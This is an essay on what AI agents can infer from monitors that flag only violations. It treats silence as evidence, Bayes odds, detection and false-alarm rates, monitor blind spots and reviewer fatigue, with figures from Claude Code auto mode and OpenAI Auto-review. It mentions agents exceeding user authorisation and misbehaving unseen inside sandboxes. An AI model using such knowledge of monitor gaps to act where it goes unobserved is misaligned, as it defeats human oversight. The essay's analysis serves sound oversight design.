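# What AI agents can learn when oversight reports only violations

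## What a monitor that only reports violations tells an agent

In rejection-only oversight, a monitor signals when an AI agent's action breaks a rule and sends nothing otherwise. An AI agent is a system, today usually built on a language model, that takes actions such as running commands or placing orders. The monitor can be a person or another program. Companies already supervise coding agents in a similar way because approving every command by hand is slow and tiring. The agent seldom has a complete statement of the rule, so it has to infer some of what it may do from the objections it receives and from the many actions that draw none.

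Suppose a company gives an agent a payment card and the job of buying office supplies. The finance manager wants no single purchase above $500 but has never written that down. A monitoring program checks purchases for the manager. The agent buys a $900 desk and gets a message that the purchase broke company policy. It buys $40 of printer paper and gets no message. It now has to decide whether it may buy a $450 chair.

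The *rule* is the manager's true division of purchases into permitted and forbidden ones. Here it is a single number, but real rules are often more complicated. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026) describes a case in which a company approves a renewal with a named supplier and the agent finds a cheaper quote from another seller. The cheaper purchase is within the card's limit but is not what the company approved.

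A *flag* is the monitor's signal that an action was forbidden. A *denial* is a flag that blocks a payment before it goes through. *Silence* is the absence of any signal after an action. Monitors sometimes miss forbidden purchases and flag permitted ones. The *detection rate*, d, is the probability that the monitor flags a forbidden purchase, and the *false alarm rate*, f, is the probability that it flags a permitted one. If the monitor flags 80 of every 100 purchases above $500 and 1 of every 200 below, then d is 0.8 and f is 0.005.

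Those two numbers don't show where the misses fall. Suppose someone set the program's limit to $600 by mistake. It now flags every purchase above $600 and none below, so the *enforced boundary*, the line between actions that are flagged and actions that are not, is $100 above the rule's limit. If a fifth of all forbidden purchases cost between $500 and $600, d is again 0.8, the same as for a monitor that misses one violation in five at random. When the misses are random, some purchases just above $500 are still flagged, so an agent with enough experience could find the limit from the flags. It could not do so with the mistyped setting, however many flags it saw.

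### Two asymmetries

This feedback is one-sided for two separate reasons. The monitor signals only violations, and the agent gets a signal about a purchase only if it tries to make it. The table shows what the agent receives in each case.

| | The rule permits the purchase | The rule forbids the purchase |
|---|---|---|
| The agent buys | Silence, or a false alarm with probability f | A flag with probability d, otherwise silence |
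| The agent refrains | Nothing | Nothing |

Silence appears in both columns of the top row because the monitor signals only violations. Statisticians study this problem under the name positive-unlabeled learning, in which some positive examples (here, violations) are labeled and no negative ones are, so an unlabeled example can belong to either class. *Learning from positive and unlabeled data* (2018), a survey of the field, defines the label frequency as the probability that a positive example is labeled, which corresponds to the detection rate. In the survey's setup, every label is correct, which amounts to setting f to zero.

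The bottom row is empty for a different reason. No purchase took place, so there was nothing to flag. Learning theorists call this apple tasting, after a learner who can find out whether an apple is good only by eating it. *Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a spam filter, which gets corrections on the messages it lets through and usually none on those it discards. In the formal model in *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami, 2026), the learner's history holds a star instead of a label for every item it passed up. The blank after a refusal differs from silence after a purchase, because the monitor could have flagged the purchase.

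Either asymmetry can occur without the other. If the monitor answered "fine" or "forbidden" after every purchase, the top row would be complete but the bottom row would still be empty. If an auditor instead went through the supplier's whole catalogue and marked some of the forbidden items, the agent would learn about items it had never tried, but an unmarked item could still be forbidden.

The remedies differ too. A more careful monitor raises d and makes silence after a purchase more informative. It does nothing for an agent that has settled on a limit of $300, never attempts the $450 chair, and so never gives the monitor an occasion to correct it. (An attempt is enough. Under a monitor that issues denials, the agent can learn that a purchase is forbidden without the money leaving the account.)

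### Why a monitor might send nothing

After the agent has acted, silence can have three causes:

1. The rule permits the action.
2. The monitor examined the action and missed the violation.
3. The monitor never examined the action.

Misses and gaps in coverage both lower the detection rate, d. If the program reads a random 60% of purchases and recognises 90% of the violations among them, d is 0.6 × 0.9, or 0.54. The two failures can still be quite different for a learner, because the monitor may flag a violation the next time if it missed it by chance, but it will never flag one in a kind of purchase it never reads.

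Deployed systems show both. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an "auto mode" in which a classifier (a model that sorts actions into allowed and blocked) stands in for a human approver. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the classifier let through 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorised, and blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions from ordinary internal traffic. For actions the classifier examines, the detection rate d is therefore about 0.83 and the false-alarm rate f about 0.004. The estimate of d rests on roughly nine misses, so a true miss rate from about 10% to 30% would fit the data. File edits inside the user's project never reach the classifier. Silence after such an edit therefore reflects the designers' advance decision to exempt the whole category, which they made partly because version control lets people review the edits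 later.

Human monitors can have far lower detection rates than a classifier. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked through coding sessions where one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic was testing its own product in a staged environment where testers had none of their own work at stake, so the size of the gap may not carry over to other settings. The decline matters more here because approval or silence from a tiring reviewer late in a session is weaker evidence that an action was acceptable than the same response earlier, and the agent may have no way to tell the difference.

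At the other extreme, a perfect monitor examines every purchase and flags every forbidden one, so d is 1. A purchase that draws no flag must then be allowed, and the agent can treat silence as approval. False alarms don't weaken this inference, but they make flags less reliable. If f is also zero, the agent can correctly classify every purchase it attempts, and explicit approvals would add no information. Even then, the bottom row of the table stays empty.

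To infer from a monitor's silence that an action was correct, an agent also has to know what sort of monitor it has. In *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues sorted 227 people by how they taught a learning program with rewards and punishments. Only 6 usually punished errors and left correct actions without comment, so their silence suggested that an action was correct. Another 125 usually rewarded correct actions and mostly ignored errors, so their silence suggested a mistake. In the paper's comparison of two learning programs, the one that inferred each trainer's habit from the feedback reached a fully correct policy in 50% of sessions, while the one that assumed trainers nearly always respond did so in 23%.

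Announcing what silence means may not make feedback more useful. In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015) had 26 people judge the moves of a Pac-Man player, and the people stayed silent about 30% of the time. Some were told that the player would take silence to mean it had made no mistake, and their judgements were less useful for teaching. A learner using them averaged 447 points on one board and 371 on another, compared with 462 and 413 for judgements given under open-ended instructions. This was one small experiment with human teachers, and an automated monitor does not change its behaviour when told what its silence means. Its designers can at least tell the agent which actions the monitor examines and roughly how many violations it misses.

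### Learning in training and learning within a task

A flag can change what an agent does in two ways. During training, a developer turns flags into penalties, and an algorithm uses them to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. This change persists after the task ends. Within a task, the weights stay fixed, but the flag can affect the agent's next action as text in its context, the record of messages and results that the model reads before each step. *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (2026) counts demonstrations and an agent's own stored experience among the evidence that can work this way, without any lasting update to the model. A purchasing agent that reads "over the limit" at ten o'clock can avoid a similar order at eleven, but it will have lost that information by next week unless the system saves it in external memory.

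Neither changing an agent's context nor updating its weights is always better. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) cites work in which optimising the prompt beat reinforcement learning on fixed training data, and other work in which weight updates beat in-context learning on an adversarial instruction-following task.

When the monitor reports nothing during a task, the agent's context contains only a receipt showing that the order went through. In training, the developer has to decide what penalty, if any, to assign when the monitor reports nothing, and a penalty of zero treats a missed violation exactly like a permitted purchase.

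### Counting mistakes

To say how well an agent learns, theorists first fix a *hypothesis class*, the set of rules that the learner considers possible. For the purchasing agent it might hold ten rules, one for each limit from $100 to $1,000 in steps of $100. Each time a possible purchase comes up, the agent either buys or refrains. It makes a mistake if it buys something forbidden or passes up something permitted. Its *regret* after T decisions is

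regret = (the agent's mistakes) − (the mistakes of the best single rule in the class on the same T decisions).

Regret is measured against the rule that turns out best in hindsight. Raman and colleagues call a class of rules learnable if some algorithm's expected regret grows more slowly than the number of decisions, T, whatever sequence of cases arrives. The average regret per decision then shrinks towards zero.

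If the true rule belongs to the class, the problem is *realizable*. A $500 limit is one of the ten candidates, so the best rule makes no mistakes and regret is the number of mistakes the agent makes. In the *agnostic* case, even the best rule in the class may make mistakes. If the manager also forbids purchases from unapproved suppliers, for example, no spending limit captures the whole rule. Over 200 decisions, the best limit might misjudge 12 purchases and the agent 30, which gives a regret of 18. Noisy labels also make a problem agnostic, as when a manager judges the same purchase differently on different days.

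An agent can therefore have low regret and still commit many violations. An agent that matched the best limit perfectly would have zero regret but would still get those 12 purchases wrong. A larger class that included rules about suppliers could remove these errors, but the agent would then have to distinguish more candidate rules using the same few flags.

Another problem with rejection-only oversight is that the monitor can be wrong. In the apple-tasting model of Devale and colleagues, a learner that takes an item sees its true label, but the purchasing agent sees only whether the monitor flags a purchase. Suppose the monitor is mistakenly set to $600. An agent that buys everything up to $600 makes no mistakes by the standard of the flags, but by the standard of the rule, every $550 purchase is a mistake.

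### How rare rejections are

Flags may also be scarce. Auto-review is a system for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex works inside a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files and networks it can reach, and when it asks to do something outside, a separate reviewing agent decides. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, published a snapshot of 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI in April 2026:

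| Actions | Number |
|---|---|
| All actions | 10,000 |
| Inside the sandbox, with no review | 9,280 |
| Reviewed | 720 |
| Approved | 713 |
| Denied | 7 |

The snapshot is illustrative, and Trębacz and colleagues note that the ratios depend on the use, the environment and the sandbox settings. Taken at face value, it contains one denial for every 103 reviews and one for about every 1,430 actions. The reviewer had looked at about 7% of the 9,993 actions that met no objection. The sandbox limits the harm that the other 93% could do, but Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model could misbehave inside it in ways the reviewer never sees.

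Auto-review gives the agent more information than the purchasing monitor does. An agent that asks to run a command outside the sandbox and then sees it running can infer that the request was approved. A denial comes with a rationale and, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, an instruction to find a materially safer alternative or stop and ask the user. If the review times out, the agent learns this, and also that a timeout alone does not prove the action unsafe.

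Explaining a denial matters a good deal when denials are this rare. If the purchasing monitor blocks a $700 order from a new supplier without explanation, the problem could be the price, the supplier, or both, and the agent would need further attempts to find out which. The explanation "over the limit" would tell it immediately. An agent that makes ten purchases a day and is denied at the snapshot's rate would wait almost five months, on average, for its next denial.

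## How much silence proves

Between one denial and the next, the purchasing agent may place more than a thousand orders that draw no response. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the weight of each one. Let v be the probability, before any signal, that a given purchase is forbidden. Silence can then come about in two ways. The purchase is forbidden and the monitor fails to flag it, which has probability v(1 − d), or the purchase is permitted and the monitor raises no false alarm, which has probability (1 − v)(1 − f). The chance that a silent purchase was forbidden is the first probability divided by the sum of the two:

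P(forbidden | silence) = v(1 − d) / [v(1 − d) + (1 − v)(1 − f)]

Suppose 100 of 1,000 purchases are forbidden, so v is 0.1, and the monitor never raises a false alarm. If d is 0.9, the monitor misses 10 of the 100. It is silent after those 10 and all 900 permitted purchases, so a purchase it doesn't report has a 10 in 910 chance of being forbidden, about 1.1%. If d is 0.2, the monitor misses 80, and the chance is 80 in 980, or about 8.2%. The agent started at 10%, so it learns very little from silence when d is 0.2.

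Both detection rates are realistic. Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI's Auto-review denied 90.3% of the synthetic test cases in which an agent overreached. The paid testers in Anthropic's experiment rejected 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands. If a reviewer with the testers' detection rate raises no objection, a 10% suspicion should fall only to about 8.8%.

An agent's confidence after a silence depends on both the silence and what the agent already believed. Silence multiplies the agent's prior odds that the purchase is forbidden (the chance that it is forbidden divided by the chance that it is not) by (1 − d)/(1 − f). With f at zero, that factor is 0.1 for the better monitor and 0.8 for the worse one. If only one purchase in a thousand is forbidden, the agent will be at least 99.9% sure after a silence that the purchase is allowed, even when nobody is watching and all of its confidence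 comes from the prior.

When d equals f, the factor is 1 and silence carries no information. One real monitor came close to this. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (2026) tested the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode on 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, where the user's aim was clear but the scope or risk of the action was not. According to the counts in besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, the system let through 115 of 142 unauthorised actions and blocked 22 of 111 authorised ones, so d was 0.19 and f was 0.198. Unauthorised actions made up 56.1% of everything the agent did and 56.4% of what went through without a block. These are not the rates for everyday work, because the requests were chosen to be hard and another language model did most of the labelling, with human checks. They do show that d and f depend on the kind of case as well as the monitor.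 An agent that applied the published 17% miss rate to ambiguous requests would read far too much into silence.

A flag is also much stronger evidence than a silence. With d at 0.2 and f at 0.005, a flag multiplies the odds of a violation by 40, while a silence multiplies them by about 0.8, so it takes about 17 independent silences to cancel one flag. False alarms weaken flags much more than they weaken silences. If d is 0.9, v is 0.1 and f rises from zero to 0.1, the chance that a silent purchase was forbidden rises only from 1.1% to 1.2%, but the share of flags that are false rises from zero to half.

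### Repeated silences

Even a poor monitor becomes informative if the agent can wait through repeated orders. Suppose the agent orders the same kind of item ten times and hears nothing. If the monitor misses violations at random, independently on each order, a forbidden item would go unreported all ten times with probability (1 − d)¹⁰. For d = 0.2, that is about 0.107, and the chance that the item is forbidden drops from 10% to about 1.2%.

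The calculation changes if the monitor always catches 20% of the forbidden kinds of purchase and never catches the other 80%. Its detection rate is still 0.2 if the kinds are equally common, but the agent learns nothing more by repeating an order after the first silence. If the monitor missed a forbidden item once, it will miss it every time. Later silences are therefore certain, and the probability that the item is forbidden stays at 8.2%.

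Real monitors probably fall in between. The middle column below describes one that never catches half of the forbidden kinds and catches the other half 40% of the time, which again gives d = 0.2.

| Silences for the same kind of purchase | Random misses | Blind to half the forbidden kinds | Blind to 80%, always catches the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.2% | 8.2% | 8.2% |
| 3 | 5.4% | 6.3% | 8.2% |
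| 10 | 1.2% | 5.3% | 8.2% |
| 50 | under 0.001% | 5.3% | 8.2% |

If the monitor cannot detect a share b of the forbidden kinds, the probability cannot fall below vb/(vb + 1 − v), which is 5.3% for the middle column. So for an agent with a long history, b matters much more than d, but published miss rates give d and seldom b.

The limited evidence suggests that overseers tend to miss the same kinds of violation repeatedly. Anthropic examined actions that its classifier wrongly let through and found that most got through because the classifier had detected the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to it. A request of the same form would presumably lead to the same error. Human judges are also likely to repeat their errors. Cederborg and colleagues note that a teacher who misjudges a move once may well do so again, but the learning program in their Pac-Man experiment treats each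 judgement as 70% reliable and, as an acknowledged approximation, independent of the others. After ten approvals of the same move, the program calculates a 99.98% probability that the move is good, although all ten could come from one misunderstanding.

An overseer can partly check from the records whether violations are missed by chance or because the reviewer can't detect them. If the reviewer flagged near-identical purchases on some days and not on others, chance plays a part in the misses. If the reviewer always flags some kinds of purchase and never flags the rest, the unflagged kinds may include both permitted purchases and violations the reviewer can't detect, and more records of the same sort won't separate them. A second reviewer who works differently would help more than another thousand unflagged purchases from the first.

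### Why flags do not reveal the detection rate

The Bayes calculation needs d, which an agent can't estimate from the flags alone. With no false alarms, the share of purchases that draw a flag is v × d. The agent can measure this product as precisely as it likes by making more purchases, but many pairs of v and d give the same product. Each row below produces 20 flags per 1,000 purchases.

| Share of purchases forbidden (v) | Detection rate (d) | Chance that a silent purchase was forbidden |
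|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.0 | 0% |
| 2.5% | 0.8 | 0.5% |
| 10% | 0.2 | 8.2% |
| 40% | 0.05 | 38.8% |

An agent in the first row is right to treat silence as permission, but an agent in the last row breaks the rule in more than a third of its unflagged purchases, even though both see the same overall flag rate. False alarms make the inference harder, because the flag rate becomes vd + (1 − v)f and the agent must estimate three unknowns from one number.

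A falling flag rate is just as ambiguous. It could mean that the agent is learning the rule, which lowers v, or that the reviewer is tiring, which lowers d. A reviewer who tired as fast as the testers in Anthropic's study would end up sending about 70% fewer correct flags even if the agent's behaviour had not changed.

The same problem arises in positive-unlabeled learning. The survey *Learning from positive and unlabeled data* gives the same relation, with the label frequency equal to the share of examples that are labeled divided by the share that are truly positive. Anyone who knows either the label frequency or the positive share can work out the other, but learning both requires an assumption about how the labels came about.

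The usual assumption is that the labelled positives are a uniform random sample of all positives. In the purchasing case, every forbidden purchase would have the same chance d of a flag, whatever its price or supplier. Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, showed how much follows from this. For any purchase x,

P(flag | x) = d × P(forbidden | x).

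A learner can therefore train an ordinary classifier to predict flags, treating every unflagged purchase as permitted. The classifier's scores will still rank purchases correctly, because a purchase that is more likely to be flagged is also more likely to be forbidden. To get the probability that a purchase is forbidden, the learner divides its score by d.

The agent still has to estimate d, and for this it needs some outside information. Suppose it knows from the written policy that gift cards are always forbidden, and the company's old records show 50 gift-card purchases, 10 of them flagged. Then d is about 0.2. If the monitor flags 2% of all purchases, about 10% of all purchases must be forbidden, which corresponds to the third row of the table. An overseer can also supply the missing number directly by auditing a random sample of unflagged actions and telling the agent the results. The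 later discussion of partial monitoring covers this remedy.

The anchor is only as reliable as the assumption that detection is uniform. With the monitor mistakenly set to $600, a learner that makes this assumption will conclude that d is 1 and that the limit is $600, and everything it observes will be consistent with those conclusions.

A more general assumption lets the chance of a flag, which the survey calls the propensity score, vary with the features of the case. Someone who knows the score for each kind of purchase can correct for it and learn without bias. Learning without known scores requires further assumptions, and *Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration* (2025) argues that existing methods either have to estimate the scores or assume too restrictive a labelling process.

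One intermediate assumption that suits monitors quite well is that a positive example is less likely to be labeled the more it resembles a negative one, just as mild cases of a disease more often go undiagnosed. A monitor that fits this assumption catches the $5,000 order more reliably than the $510 one. The survey shows that, under this assumption, the purchases most likely to be flagged are still the most likely to be forbidden. A purchase that scores below everything the monitor has flagged can count as reliably permitted. But flags become scarce near the limit, so silence is weakest as evidence for the purchases the agent is most likely to be unsure of.

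The simplest and most naive assumption, according to the survey, is that every unlabelled example is negative. For a purchasing agent, this amounts to setting d to 1. Language-model agents sometimes make this assumption, as a later section describes.

### How much information the flags carry

Even with the right assumptions, there may be too few flags to learn much from. Information theory limits how much the signals can convey. An answer to a yes-or-no question carries one bit if both answers were equally likely, and much less if that answer was nearly certain in advance. In the Auto-review snapshot, 7 of 10,000 actions were denied. At that rate, each denial carries about 10.5 bits because it is so unexpected, and each non-denial carries about 0.001. The seven denials carry about 73 bits and the 9,993 non-denials about 10, for a total of just under 84. (The general formula is 10,000 × H(0.0007),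 where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).) If the 10,000 signals had been split evenly between approvals and denials, the limit would be 10,000 bits.

Whether 84 bits is a lot depends on how much the agent has to learn. Picking one of ten possible spending limits takes 3.3 bits, so a handful of flags could in principle identify the right one. But if a rule covers 200 unrelated kinds of action, each with a 10% chance of being forbidden, describing it takes about 94 bits on average, more than the feedback on all 10,000 actions can provide. An agent could learn a rule covering that many kinds of action from this feedback only if it already knew how some of them were related, for example that whatever holds for deleting one shared folder holds for deleting another.

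The true amount is lower than the ceiling because the agent learns little more from two denials for the same reason than from one. When misses are random, part of the 84 bits also reflects only which violations the monitor happened to catch. But the figure covers only the pattern of denials, not the written reasons Auto-review sends with them.

### What people mean when they do not respond

So far the monitor has been a program that either objects or stays silent. Human teachers can also praise, so the meaning of their silence depends on their habits. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, describe a teacher who misjudges an action with probability ε. After judging an action correct, the teacher stays silent with probability μ⁺, and after judging it wrong, with probability μ⁻.

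A teacher who mostly punishes might have μ⁺ = 0.9, μ⁻ = 0.1 and ε = 0.05. This teacher stays silent after 86% of correct actions and 14% of wrong ones, so each silence divides the odds of a mistake by about six. A teacher who mostly rewards might have the two μ values swapped, and then each silence multiplies the odds of a mistake by about six, even though it looks the same to the learner.

In the experiments, volunteers taught an animated dog to chase rats away from a field. A rat arrived every two seconds from one of 12 points, the dog ran in one of four directions, and the volunteer could reward it, punish it or do nothing. The dog's learning program treated each response as evidence about which direction the volunteer wanted, much like the Bayes calculation above. In the first study, it reached a fully correct policy in 53% of sessions, compared with 17% and 19% for two programs that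 treated responses as numerical rewards to maximise. The winning program assumed that silence was equally likely after right and wrong moves and so ignored it, which means that reading silence did not account for this gain. The benefit of reading silence appeared in the second study, the comparison of two programs described earlier.

Loftin and colleagues simulated the case closest to rejection-only oversight. They placed a learner in a grid world with 192 possible target behaviours and gave it an artificial teacher that nearly always punished errors and rarely rewarded anything. They varied only how the learner interpreted the teacher's silence.

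| How the learner read silence | Steps until it identified the behaviour | Explicit signals it needed |
|---|---|---|
| As a sign of a correct action | 51 | 11 |
| It inferred the teacher's habit | 76 | 15 |
| It ignored silence | 191 | 37 |
| As a sign of an error | Failed in most runs | – |

With a teacher who responded to almost every action, the matching learner took 47 steps and needed about 40 signals. So a learner that correctly understood the punishing teacher was about as fast with a quarter of the feedback. This is the best evidence here that a monitor can leave out approvals without slowing learning much, but the conditions were close to ideal. The artificial teacher followed the same formula that the learner assumed, its misses were random, and the learner could use each response to learn about all 192 behaviours at once. The 51 and the 76 also have wide, overlapping margins of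 error, so the difference between them is much less certain than the gap between either figure and 191.

Few people choose to teach this way. The 227 cases from the volunteer studies mentioned earlier were training sessions completed by 105 people, and only 6 of the sessions relied mainly on punishment. The volunteers included members of dog-training groups, where rewarding good behaviour and ignoring bad is standard practice, so Loftin and colleagues repeated the exercise with paid workers on Mechanical Turk, an online labour market. In some sessions they also replaced the dog with a robot, a snake or an arrow, which made no significant difference. Of 519 sessions, 446 used both reward and punishment regularly, 59 used mainly reward and just 4 used mainly punishment. An agent that takes an ordinary person's silence as approval is therefore assuming that the person teaches in a rare way,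 unless the person has no means of expressing approval or has agreed to speak up only about mistakes.

A teacher's habits can also change during a session. In the first volunteer study, 10 of the 64 sessions that began with mostly rewards ended with regular punishment as well. Loftin, Peng and colleagues report in *Learning Something from Nothing* that these switches often coincided with better performance by the dog, perhaps because teachers wanted to preserve what it had learned. One participant described letting mistakes pass at first because the dog was new to the task, then punishing them later. For this participant, silence after an error meant patience at the start, but by the end it would have meant that they had missed the error or approved of the action. A learner that assumes one fixed habit would misread silence in part of such a session.

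Cederborg and colleagues distinguished what teachers mean by silence from how the learner interprets it. All 26 teachers judged the same recorded Pac-Man moves twice, first under open-ended instructions and then, on mirrored copies of the videos, under new instructions. Half were now told that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it had made no mistake, and half that it would take silence to mean it could have done better. As reported earlier, telling teachers that silence would mean no mistake made their judgements less useful. When teachers were told it would mean Pac-Man could have done better, scores were only 3 points lower on each board than under the open-ended instructions.

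The researchers then varied how the learner interpreted silence in the recorded data. Treating silence as "good" worked better than treating it as "bad", even with teachers who had been told that silence meant "bad". Most of the recorded moves were decent, since the experimenters had played the games themselves and won some of them, so this result doesn't establish that people naturally mean silence as approval. When Cederborg and colleagues ignored the teachers' judgements and marked every recorded move as good, the learner did significantly better than when they marked every move as bad. With v this low, a learner that assumes silence means "good" will do well whatever the teachers meant, but the same assumption could fail with an agent that makes more mistakes.

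### Robots and the people who watch them

Roboticists have built working systems that treat silence as weak approval. A person watches a robot and takes over the controls when something goes wrong. The robot learns from the takeover and can also learn from the stretches when the person left it alone.

Expert Intervention Learning, an early method by Spencer and colleagues, has the robot imitate its own actions from the stretches when nobody intervened. Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025) point out in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* that a person takes over only once trouble is visible, so the robot's actions just before a takeover may have caused the trouble even though nobody objected to them. Expert Intervention Learning therefore needs a carefully tuned setting to decide which of the unopposed actions to trust. Peng and colleagues instead give a value of +1 to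 the person's actions and −1 to the robot actions the person overrides. The value of an unopposed action depends on the situations it leads to, so one that tends to end in a takeover gets a low value. With this method they trained two mobile robots, one to avoid obstacles and one to follow a person, in under 15 minutes each.

Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, model the decision to intervene. The person compares the value of the action they would take themselves with the value of what they expect the robot to do, and intervenes if the difference is large enough to justify the effort:

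P(intervene) = Φ(value of own action − expected value of robot's action − c)

Here c is the effort of intervening, and Φ is the bell-curve function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose the person's own action would be better than the robot's by one unit. If intervening takes no effort, they step in 84% of the time. If c is 3, they do so about 2% of the time. The robot's error is the same in both cases, and the detection rate drops because objecting takes more effort. The robot can infer from silence only that the expected harm was not worth the effort of stopping it. The same should hold for an office reviewer who has to fill in a form for every rejection.

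Silence is also weak evidence because, in the formula, the person must decide before the robot acts, so they respond to what they expect it to do. If they trust the robot too much, they will stay silent through actions they would have stopped. Korkmaz and Bıyık list the assumption that people's expectations are accurate among the limits of their model.

Still, the approach worked on a real robot arm that had to fit an octagonal block through a tight hole. The arm's initial policy could not complete the task, but after four rounds of three supervised attempts each, it succeeded 80% of the time. Methods without a model of the person's decision to intervene improved little. In a study with 10 people, the model also predicted interventions better than a plain neural network.

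More recent data cast doubt on the central formula. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) recorded 8 people supervising a simulated robot arm on three tasks, about 200,000 steps in all. They then trained a strong reference policy for each task and used it to score every action. The robot's actions at the moment of a takeover scored nearly the same as its other actions, though they should have scored worse if people were objecting to bad actions. Takeovers differed from other moments in that the robot had stopped making progress over the preceding steps. By the same measure, people's actions during takeovers were worse than the reference policy's and worse than those the same people took in full demonstrations.

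For a supervisor like this, the detection rate depends on what the learner is trying to infer. Silence is almost worthless as evidence that a single action was good, because d is close to f, but it is decent evidence that the last stretch of work was making progress. Eight people steering a simulated arm are a small sample, and they were judging success at a task rather than checking actions against a rule. But people who supervise software agents also tend to follow the progress of the job, and an agent that breaks a rule while making good progress may give them little reason to look closer.

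## Finding a boundary from examples of violations alone

If a supervisor's silence can mean so little, an agent might ignore it and learn only from flags. We assume for now that the monitor never raises a false alarm, so every flag marks a real violation.

The purchasing agent knows that the rule is a single spending limit, L, and that every purchase above L is forbidden. It has received flags at $900, $700 and $620. A flag at price p means that p is above the limit, so the agent knows that

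L < 900, L < 700 and L < 620.

Only the lowest flag matters, because a limit below $620 is also below the other two prices. The flags give no lower bound on the limit L, which could be $619, $500 or zero. More flags could never rule out zero, because a limit of zero forbids everything the monitor could flag. An unflagged purchase would rule it out if the agent knew that the monitor catches every violation. For example, if the agent then spent $500 without being flagged, it could conclude that 500 ≤ L < 620.

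Of the ten candidate limits listed earlier, from $100 to $1,000, eight remain after the flag at $900 and six after the flag at $700. The flag at $620 removes none of those six. The trusted silence at $500 removes four, leaving $500 and $600.

A spending limit is an easy case, because a flag at one price means that every higher price is also forbidden. Suppose instead that the company buys 20 unrelated kinds of item and the monitor has flagged three of them. Every rule that forbids those three fits the evidence, and there are 2¹⁷, or 131,072, such rules. They range from the one that forbids only the three flagged kinds to the one that forbids everything. If gift cards are among the other 17 kinds, exactly half of these rules forbid them, so the flags give the agent no information about gift cards. To learn about an unflagged kind, the agent has to assume something in advance about which rules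 are possible.

### The smallest rule that fits

The *closure algorithm* is one way to use such an assumption. From the hypothesis class, it picks the smallest forbidden set that contains every flagged action. It treats everything outside that set as permitted until a new flag forces it to pick a larger one.

Say the company freezes purchases for one run of consecutive days each month while it closes its accounts, and the agent doesn't know which days. It receives flags for purchases on the 26th and the 29th. The smallest run that contains both goes from the 26th to the 29th, so the agent can conclude that the 27th and 28th are frozen too, although it has never tried to buy anything on those days. It still treats the 25th as open. If a purchase on the 25th is flagged, the agent extends its estimate of the freeze to include that day.

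This works because the class is *closed under intersection*, meaning that the overlap of any two forbidden sets in the class is also in the class. (The overlap of two runs of days is itself a run, or no days.) The algorithm can therefore have the agent avoid the overlap of all the sets that fit the flags. The true forbidden set is one of these, so the overlap lies inside it. The agent therefore never avoids a permitted purchase, and its only mistakes are violations. Each flagged violation brings its set closer to the true one. Approvals could only correct needless caution, so they would not help this agent.

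Spending limits are closed under intersection too. With limits in whole cents, the flag at $620 leads the algorithm to a limit of $619.99. If the true limit is $500, an unlucky agent could need about 12,000 more flags to reach it, lowering its estimate one cent at a time.

The algorithm fails when the class doesn't include the overlaps between its forbidden sets. Suppose the manager forbids either all orders above $500 or all orders from new suppliers, and the agent considers no other rule. A flag on a $700 order from a new supplier fits both rules, and neither forbidden set contains the other, so there is no smallest one to pick. If the agent guesses that the problem was price when it was the supplier, it will refuse expensive orders from established suppliers, which the manager allows. Only a flag on an order of $500 or less from a new supplier would reveal the error.

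A designer can often repair this by adding the missing overlaps to the class. *Learning Indexed Families of Recursive Languages from Positive Data* (Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles, 2007) describes a learner that always guesses the overlap of the candidates that fit its examples, even if that overlap was not an original candidate. The purchasing agent would begin by avoiding only expensive orders from new suppliers, and would widen the prohibition if later flags showed it was too narrow.

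False alarms are a more serious problem for an agent that ignores silence. One mistaken flag on $40 of printer paper would lower the agent's limit to $39.99, and no later flag could raise it. At the false alarm rate of 0.005 used earlier, 200 permitted orders produce one mistaken flag on average. A practical version of the algorithm would have to require several flags before extending a prohibition, or allow an approval to cancel a prohibition.

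### When flags can identify the rule

In 1967 the computer scientist E. Mark Gold asked when a learner can work out a language from examples of correct sentences alone. A language in his model is a set of strings, so the mathematics applies equally to a set of forbidden purchases. The agent receives flags in any order, with repeats allowed, and every forbidden purchase is eventually flagged. After each flag, the agent names a rule. It succeeds if it eventually names the right rule and never changes it afterward.

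Gold proved that no learner can succeed on a class that contains every finite set and at least one infinite set. For example, a manager might either blacklist particular suppliers, in a list of any finite length, or forbid all new suppliers, whose number is unlimited. The agent has seen flags for 30 suppliers. If it always assumes that the blacklist contains only the names it has seen, a total ban will make it change its mind forever. If it concludes at some point that the ban is total, it will be wrong whenever the blacklist ended there, and no later flag can correct it, because a total ban covers every name on the blacklist. Dropping the total ban again after enough repeats doesn't help, because the flags can arrive in an order that makes the agent switch back and forth forever.

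One approved new supplier would rule out the total ban. If the agent eventually receives a correct label, "permitted" or "forbidden", for every possible purchase, it can learn any rule on a list of candidates, even if the list is infinite. It does this by always choosing the first candidate that no label has contradicted. Each wrong candidate disagrees with the true rule about some purchase, so the label for that purchase will eventually rule it out.

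In 1980 Dana Angluin worked out exactly which classes a learner can identify from one kind of example. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, restate the condition, which translates into flags as follows:

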